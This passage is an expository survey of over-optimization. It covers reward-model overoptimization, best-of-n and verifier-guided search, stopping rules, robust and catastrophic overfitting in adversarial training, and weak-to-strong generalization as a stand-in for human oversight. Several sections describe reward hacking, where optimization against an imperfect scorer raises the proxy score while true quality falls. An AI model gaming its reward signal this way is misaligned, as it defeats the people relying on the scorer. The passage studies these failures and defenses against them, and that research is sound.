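The paper presents the single correct candidate as a worst case, which makes the formula a conservative limit. But that assumption is also why accuracy falls as n grows. With Δ = σ, a single correct candidate outscores one wrong candidate 76% of the time, but it outscores all of 15 wrong candidates only 26% of the time. A model that is right half the time would typically produce eight correct and eight wrong candidates, and a correct one would then score highest 88% of the time, because selection inflates the best correct score too. If the share of correct candidates stays fixed, accuracy rises towards 100% as n grows. Such independent noise therefore can't explain why drawing more samples from the same model would make its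 answers worse.

The paper's experiment used beam search over reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long. At width k, the search keeps k partial solutions, samples k continuations of each, and keeps the best k of the k² candidates. A limit of 16 candidates therefore corresponds to a width of 4. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects at widths from 1 to 4. The search scored candidates with either perplexity, which measures how improbable text is under the model that generated it, or a process reward model, a verifier trained to judge whether each step is correct.

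| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained verifier, width 1 | Trained verifier, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The gains with the trained verifier reached 8.9 points. The losses with perplexity are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. Only the scorer changed, so the comparison is good evidence that a better scorer makes wider search more useful. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because the experiment did not measure Δ or σ, and accuracy with the trained verifier had not started to fall by width 4.

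### Over-optimization curves

The classic measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

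The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

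Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, an explicit KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller divergence without improving the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

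They also showed that simple noise cannot produce the peak. If the gold score X and the proxy's error Z are independent and Gaussian, each extra point of proxy score adds Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of gold score on average, or half a point when the variances are equal. The average gold score therefore grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls as the proxy score rises.

Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, could cause the peak. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the initial model, even under a KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can keep increasing usefulness. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so a more likely cause of the peak is systematic error,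 as in the three-response example, where the reward model always overrates the same response.

### How the peak depends on data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the improvement over the reference policy is at most about

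σ√(2 · min(K, log(pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The part with K comes from almost the same calculation as the selection effect, since a divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of exp(K) candidates. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest.

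The best amount of optimization therefore depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. The KL divergence K should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, K should be about 2.3 units higher, which in best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates. Gao and colleagues' curves show where the peak is for a given proxy, and this rule predicts how the peak should move as the training data grow.

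Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted improvement with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the height of the peak, but log M explained almost as much (99.0%). The figures for √M and M were 80.3% and 57.1%. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by only 40%, so improving the peak this way takes a great deal of data.

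These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on where to stop comes from the theory. The theory predicts that improvement levels off at large K rather than reversing. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons and therefore has none of the systematic errors that could cause a reversal.

### Knowing when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) derived a stopping rule that guarantees training will not go past the peak of the true reward. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face, then slides along the face at an angle to the proxy. Each later turn widens this angle.

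Suppose the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy is certain to increase the true reward if φ + θ is less than 90°. The rule is to stop training before the first step that fails this test. For example, if θ is 30°, training can continue while each step is less than 60° from the proxy.

If the bound on θ is too small, the rule may let training continue past the peak, and if it is too large, the rule stops training too soon and gives up some true reward. Developers of language models rarely have a reliable bound. Early stopping is also often unnecessary. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments with small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards, fully optimizing the proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in only 19.3% of cases.

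For best-of-n, the practical equivalent is to tune n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that when the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's responses, any method falls short of an ideal policy by at least ¼√(C·ε²) in the worst case. C is larger when the reference model rarely produces the ideal policy's responses. Best-of-n with the right n can match the best achievable guarantee, but only if the reference model is likely enough to produce good responses. It provably gets worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, found that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal under weaker conditions if the goal is a high win rate (how often its response beats another one).

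These results suggest that limiting the search partly compensates for an inaccurate scorer. The less accurate the scorer, the sooner the search should stop. But limiting the search only reduces the damage from the scorer's errors, and the lower bound shows that it cannot recover information the scorer lacks.

### Penalties that make thorough search safer

If limited search helps by avoiding overrated responses, an explicit penalty on such responses should make thorough search safer. Huang and colleagues tested this with a method that penalizes making a response much more likely than it is under the reference model. They proved that the method's performance does not get worse as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, but accuracy with the penalty did not fall.

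Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combined best-of-n with the minimum Bayes risk rule used in translation. Their method chooses the response with the highest value of

score + β · average similarity to the n samples.

Unusual responses therefore need a higher score to win. With up to 128 samples, the method beat ordinary best-of-n in most tests on instruction-following, helpfulness and harmlessness data, using proxies whose rankings only weakly matched the gold model's. A penalty based on KL divergence mostly failed to help, perhaps partly because it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different responses. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, so developers need held-out examples to choose it, but about ten were enough.

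A simpler remedy is to pick a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot control with 75 candidates. Moderate randomness worked better than always picking the top-scoring candidate, but no single setting was best for both performance measures under every type of error.

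Step-by-step search needs more protection because its mistakes accumulate. If wrong partial solutions displace every correct one, the search cannot recover. If this had a 5% chance of happening at each step, only 36% of searches would still have a correct partial solution after 20 steps. In one test from *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), repeated sampling without guidance overtook verifier-guided search at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32.

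*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) penalizes a set of partial solutions for being too similar to each other, because a verifier that overrates one is likely to overrate others like it. With Phi-3.5-mini and 64 candidates, this method solved 70.2% of 500 math problems, compared with 66.4% for ordinary guided search and 65.8% for best-of-n.

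One experiment tests directly whether the objective was the problem. The algorithm finds a good set of partial solutions and then improves it by swapping members. Without the swaps, accuracy on 100 questions fell from 79% to 77%, so optimizing the penalized objective more thoroughly seemed to help, though the difference is only two questions. Ordinary guided search also improved when the budget rose from 16 to 64 candidates, in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. In this range, the penalty gave better results for the same budget, but ordinary search showed no over-optimization peak for it to remove.

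### Sampling with backtracking

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) try to sample accurately from a distribution that favors high rewards, such as q, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, instead of finding the single highest-scoring response. A perfect verifier would make this easy because it could adjust each next token's probability exactly, but with an imperfect verifier, even small errors add up.

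For example, suppose a model writes strings of a, b and c at random, and the goal is to sample evenly from strings without c. A verifier overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%. Step-by-step sampling then chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, this adds about 9.5 extra a's, almost one standard deviation of the count of a's under the correct distribution. In general, the error in the distribution grows with the square root of the length.

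Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm can delete the last token of a partial response as well as add a new one. The weight for adding a token is the token's probability times the verifier's value for the longer text, and the weight for deleting one is the verifier's value for the current text. If the verifier's value for a partial response is too high, the algorithm moves to that response too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two errors offset each other. If the scores for complete responses are exact and the verifier's values for partial ones are within a constant factor of the truth, the distribution of complete responses gets as close to the target as desired. The number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the response length.

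In an experiment on generating Python test cases, backtracking matched the target distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but it did no better on the types of values. It also generally required more computation.

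## Stopping adversarial training early

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Adversarial training defends against this by searching for such changes during training and teaching the network to classify the altered images correctly. Developers approximate both parts of this procedure by cutting the search short and stopping the training early. Stopping the training early makes the network more robust, but cutting the search too short can destroy its robustness.

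### Two approximations in one objective

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the loss and δ is the change to the image. The radius ε is often 8/255, so no color value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly except for very small networks, so training uses an attack, which is a short search for a harmful δ. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random δ and repeats the step

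δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ), −ε, ε),

typically 7 to 10 times. Each step moves every color value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps the change within the radius.

An attack may miss the worst change, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Raising a lower bound guarantees that the true quantity is at least that high. Adversarial training lowers the bound instead, and the true maximum can rise even as the bound falls.

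### Robust overfitting

The robust test error is the share of new images that a network gets wrong under attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked it through long training runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end. The robust error on the training images kept falling throughout. They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

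| Data set | Limit on the change | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per color value | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per color value | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 per color value | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per color value | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The loss of robustness did not show up in ordinary accuracy. In the first CIFAR-10 run, error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust point to 13.4% at the end.

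The lowest errors in the table make early stopping look slightly better than it is, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop. With a smaller network, they held out 1,000 training images and stopped where the network scored best on those. The robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point on the test set, so developers can find a good stopping point without seeing the test set.

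Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. Doubling the network's width lowered the best error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, but the larger network still overfit, with a gap of 7 points between the two.

### The TRADES comparison

TRADES, a newer loss, adds a robustness penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally saw as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues reached 43.2% with the old loss by stopping training early. The two figures come from slightly different attacks, but the old loss with early stopping also matches TRADES when the attack is the same.

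| Loss | Stopped early, original TRADES attack | Stopped early, stronger attack | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 42.3% | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 43.4% | 45.0% | 50.6% |

TRADES would appear to gain eight points if its best result were compared with plain adversarial training at the end of its run. But plain training is ahead by one or two points when both are stopped early, and TRADES is ahead by less than one when both are trained to the end. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore comes from the stopping point. The public TRADES code stopped after 76 epochs, one epoch after its first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran it for longer, the network was most robust right after that cut.

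They conclude that early stopping could match nearly all of the gains from newer algorithms. The evidence is strongest for TRADES, which they retrained themselves. The remaining differences between the two losses are small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show that TRADES is worse.

### Explicit regularizers in place of stopping

If early stopping works as a regularizer, an explicit regularizer might replace it. Rice and colleagues tried several on the smaller network and tuned the strength of each.

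| Method | Robust test error at the end | Lowest robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (hides a patch of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| 500,000 extra images with automatic labels | 47.1% | 40.2% |

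An appendix gives 51.4% instead of 55.2% for the L2 penalty, but both figures are well above the one for early stopping. Weak penalties didn't prevent the overfitting, and strong ones did so only by making the network fit the training images poorly too. In least squares, a well-chosen L2 penalty does almost as well as early stopping, but no penalty strength did so here. Adding cutout, mixup or a penalty to early stopping also gained very little, and only the extra images made a large difference.

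### One-step attacks and sudden collapse

The inner search uses most of the compute in adversarial training, since every attack step requires another gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the least compute of any attack because it takes a single large step. It finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear over the permitted range, but it can fail badly if the loss curves. For example, suppose the loss is 4u(1 − u), where u is the size of the change as a fraction of the radius and lies between 0 and 1. A single full step from u = 0 lands at u = 1, where the loss is 0, while two steps of 0.25 reach the peak at u = 0.5, where the loss is 1.

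Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training, which researchers had long dismissed as ineffective, can work if the attack starts from a random change. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks with a strong 50-step attack. The table gives robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error.

| Attack used in training (radius 8/255) | Robust accuracy | Training time |
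|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step from zero, stopped early | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start, stopped early | 40.38% | 9 minutes |
| Seven steps | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

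Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as being as effective as multi-step training, and the best one-step result matches the 45.80% that earlier researchers published for seven steps. But when seven-step training used the same modern learning-rate schedule and other speedups, it beat one-step training by 4.6 points. The more exact inner search therefore performs better in this comparison, and the one-step attack's advantage is its speed.

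The zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a fairly robust network loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks while getting better at resisting the one-step attack used in training. A one-step attack that starts from the unmodified image changes each color value by exactly ε up or down, or not at all, so training includes no changes of intermediate size. When Wong and colleagues attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the harmful changes tended to be of intermediate size.

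Catastrophic overfitting appears even on the training images, so a five-step attack on one small batch is enough to detect it. Robust overfitting is slower, occurs under the same attack that training uses, and shows up only on new images. It can happen even when training avoids this collapse. Rice and colleagues saw robust test error rise from 53.7% to 59.8% in a one-step run that never collapsed.

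Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints of a network every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed. Between two neighboring checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack's direction had closely matched that of a multi-step attack, but became unrelated to it. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by about 70%.

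These measurements show the lower bound failing. The loss under the one-step attack barely changed while the loss under a stronger attack rose sharply, so nothing in the training loss pushed the weights back. To fix this, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This worked for a one-step method with extra loss terms that keep the averaged weights robust, but not for plain one-step training.

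Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. On this account, one-step attacks produce too narrow a range of changes. An L2 penalty did not prevent the collapse in its experiments, and limiting the size of the weights helped only partly.

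Collapse is less likely at a small radius, where the loss has less distance over which to curve. In tests from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one-step training from zero gave a robust accuracy of 74.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, both better than with a random start, but 0% at 8/255.

### More data removes the need to stop

If robust overfitting comes from having too few images, it should fade as the training set grows. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Every run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, so the networks with more data did not train longer. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

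| Generated images | Stopped at the best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The benefit of stopping early shrinks from 9 points to nothing as the number of generated images grows to about 500,000. In a second set of runs, with 20 million generated images, the best epoch came near the end whether training lasted 400 epochs or 2,400, and the longer training raised final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, the best epoch of a 400-epoch run was the 86th, and accuracy fell from 54.6% at that point to 44.9% by the end.

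This is strong evidence that the gap between the objective and the goal comes mainly from finite data. The 400-epoch run with 20 million generated images used only about 16 million samples from them in total, so most images appeared at most once and the model had little chance to memorize them. Early stopping also recovers less than adding data does. It adds about 10 points to the run without generated images, and the 20 million images add another 9 at the same length of training.

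With very little data, even attempting the inner maximum can reduce robustness. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied linear classifiers with fewer training examples than input dimensions, under attacks aimed directly at the feature that determines the class. They proved that the exact solution becomes less robust as the training radius grows, so ordinary training, which ignores attacks, is more robust. They saw the same reversal in networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked with small black masks. The proof does not cover the usual attacks that change every pixel slightly.

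### What the network learns too late

Finite data explains when robust overfitting happens, but not what goes wrong inside the network. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the overfitting to the images that are hardest to learn. In their CIFAR-10 runs, robust test accuracy started to fall just as the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change.

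The network seems to fit the hard images only by memorizing them. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% when Lee and colleagues included them in training, but was 0% when they left them out. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. But removing the hardest images also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Instead of removing them, Lee and colleagues propose softening their labels so that the network does not have to be fully confident about them.

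*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers another explanation. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. Wheels help the network rule out classes without them, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by ignoring wheels, even though this makes it less robust on new images. In their measurements, the network relied most on shared features at epoch 108 of 200, when it was also most robust, and it relied on them much less by the end.

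This evidence is mostly correlational, and the two accounts are compatible. Wei and colleagues also expect some memorization, and softer labels should help under both accounts. Both also fit the extra-data test, because training accuracy falls as the number of generated images grows, so the network may never reach the stage where memorizing images or dropping shared features helps it fit the training data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several other explanations, some based on training stability, so researchers have not settled on one cause.

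### Current practice

Choosing the stopping point on held-out images is now part of standard comparisons. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network architecture, training schedule and data. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

Even then, another part of the training procedure can determine which method scores higher. On CIFAR-10, multi-step training reached 44.33% under AutoAttack, and averaging its weights over time raised this to 50.49%. The best one-step methods, which also used weight averaging, scored about 50% in roughly 40% of the training time. That is more than five points above multi-step training without averaging, but slightly below multi-step training with it. Some newer one-step methods also remain unstable. One averaged 32% across three runs, with a standard deviation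 of 25 points.

Pan and Yao prohibit generated images, partly because a very large generated set may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. Without such images, their methods train under the conditions where Wang and colleagues found that early stopping helped most.

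## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

With enough images, adversarial training no longer needs early stopping. More data does not remove that need when the labels come from a weaker model, because the extra examples also teach the student more of its teacher's mistakes. Even so, a strong model trained on a weak model's labels often becomes more accurate than its teacher, a result researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

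The student is trained to match the teacher's labels, but the intended goal is for it to answer correctly. With unlimited data, a capable enough student would solve the training objective exactly by copying the teacher, including its errors. If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the student answers 75%, the student must disagree with the teacher on at least 15% of them, so it has not reached the exact solution. With limited data, a student can match every label it trained on and still differ from the teacher on new questions. The amount of training data therefore partly determines whether the gain depends on early stopping.

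### A stand-in for human supervision

Alignment training relies on people to judge a model's output, but people may be unable to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code, for example. To study this problem on tasks with known answers, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a large language model on labels from a small one, which stood in for the human supervisor. They hoped the large model already knew a lot about each task from pretraining, so the small model's labels only had to bring this knowledge out.

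They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, then fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's predictions for other examples. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

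| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets | The correct one of two labels | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

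In nearly every setting, the strong model outperformed the weak model that labeled its training data. But the results were worst for reward modeling, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that human supervision would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without better methods.

### Overfitting to the teacher

When teacher and student were close in size, the student's true accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, because it was learning to predict its teacher's errors on new examples. The fall began well before the student had seen every example once, so the student cannot have been memorizing repeated examples, as happens in ordinary overfitting.

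Burns and colleagues measured the damage from training too long by finding the stopping point with the highest accuracy on true labels. They call this cheating because nobody would have true labels for a task beyond human ability. On the language tasks, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping where the student best matched the weak labels. Stopping based on weak labels, which is legitimate, therefore gained only about 5 points. On reward modeling, the ideal stopping point added around 5 points. Choosing the highest of several noisy accuracy measurements may slightly inflate these gains.

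### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also tried changing the objective. Their confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the training target for a yes-or-no question as

(1 − α) · teacher's probability + α · student's answer,

where the student's answer is 1 if its probability of "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. The target is then 0.65, so the student can keep its answer, whereas plain fine-tuning would pull it towards 0.3.

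In this example, a student that started on "no" would have a target of 0.15 and would keep that answer. When α and the threshold are both 0.5 and the student can adjust each answer separately, either answer can be stable. The student's final answer therefore depends on its starting point as well as on the new objective.

The confidence loss, like early stopping, reduces overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between teacher and student was large, choosing the stopping point on true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 points with the confidence loss. The loss had apparently already prevented about two thirds of the overfitting that ideal stopping would have avoided.

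With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss also raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is the most favorable pair, so the comparison with the 15 points is rough, but better stopping alone seems unlikely to produce such a gain. Early stopping limits how far the labels can move the student, while the confidence loss adds information from the student's own predictions. Consistent with this, the confidence loss made students agree with their teachers less often, mainly on questions the teachers got wrong. In a few settings, students matched the true labels more often than the labels they had trained on.

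Reinforcing a student model's own predictions is not always worthwhile. Lang and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with the confidence loss, using the open 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B as the student.

| Teacher | Data set | PGR, plain fine-tuning | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science questions) | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21.4% | 27.5% |
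| GPT-2 | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 3.9% | −10.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% |

With GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence loss made the student worse than its teacher on BoolQ. Lang and colleagues instead train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, and use the student's own label only when it probably can. This raised PGR on BoolQ to 14.9% with the GPT-2 teacher and gave the best result in all six comparisons, but training the predictor requires other data sets with true labels.

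### Learning each component at its own rate

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effect does not require a student like GPT-4 and shows how early stopping alone can produce it. The paper studies two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher is weak because it has few neurons, and the student has many more.

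*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time in this setting. The teacher fits the true function as well as its few neurons allow. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and trains by gradient flow on the teacher's predictions. The teacher's function is a sum of components. As in least squares, the student has copied a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each component by time t, where the rate ψ differs between components. At infinite time, the student has copied every component completely, so it has the same error as the teacher. Early stopping helps if the student learns the true function quickly and the teacher's errors slowly.

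For example, let the true function be a single component of size 1, which the student learns at rate 1. The teacher gets this component right but adds an error of size 0.5 in another component, which the student learns at rate 0.01. The table also includes a second teacher, whose predictions are 0.8 times the first teacher's.

| Stopping time | Share of true component copied | Share of error copied | Student's squared error, first teacher | Student's squared error, scaled teacher |
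|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0.135 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.0006 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 100% | 39.3% | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.247 | 0.198 |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.200 |

With the first teacher, stopping at t = 5 makes the squared error about 400 times smaller than training to convergence does. At that point the student is still far from the optimum of its stated objective, since its squared distance from the teacher's function is 0.23.

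Oliveira and Paquette prove that for a true function of size 1, the student's squared error can never be lower than the square of the teacher's squared error. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a similar limit. The limit assumes a teacher whose error cannot be reduced just by rescaling its predictions. The first teacher does not meet this assumption, because multiplying its predictions by 0.8 lowers its squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. Its student's error of 0.0006 can therefore be below 0.25² = 0.0625, and the limit applies only to the scaled teacher.

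The student's limit comes from the scaled teacher's coefficient on the true component, which is 0.8. A student that starts from zero can copy at most this much, so it misses at least 0.2 and has a squared error of at least 0.2² = 0.04. With the best scaling, the amount missing from the true component always equals the teacher's squared error, so the student's limit is the square of the teacher's squared error. At t = 5 the student is already close to this limit. Rescaling makes the teacher more accurate but its best student much less accurate, so a teacher's own error is a poor guide to how accurate its student can be.

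If the true function is simple enough, the student can reach the limit, up to a constant factor, without precise timing. Oliveira and Paquette group components by degree, a measure of how complicated a pattern is. Learning a component of even degree k takes time that grows as d^(k+1), where d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions, a degree-four component takes very roughly 10,000 times as long as a degree-two one. The teacher's errors are mostly in complicated components near the edge of its capacity, so the student has plenty of time to learn a simple function before it starts to copy those errors.

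The results for these networks assume that they behave like a simpler Gaussian model. Oliveira and Paquette did not prove this assumption, but simulations with up to 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely. In Medvedev and colleagues' version, the student is infinitely wide and the teacher has effectively unlimited data, so only early stopping can help the student, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. The theory therefore proves that early stopping can be enough, but not that it explains the results with GPT-4.

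### When no stopping time works

The best stopping time depends on the true function, which is unknown during training. If the two rates in the example were reversed, a student of the first teacher would copy nearly all of the error by t = 5 but only 4.9% of the true component. Its squared error would then be 1.15, worse than if it had learned nothing. Training to convergence would be best in that case.

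A function can also have parts that need different stopping times. Oliveira and Paquette give an example that is mostly of degree two, with a small part of degree four. By the time the student has learned the degree-four part, it has also copied degree-four errors that the teacher made while fitting the main part. If the teacher's squared error is L, the best student's error is then about L^(5/3) instead of L². For L = 0.001, the student's error is roughly 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, ignoring constant factors.

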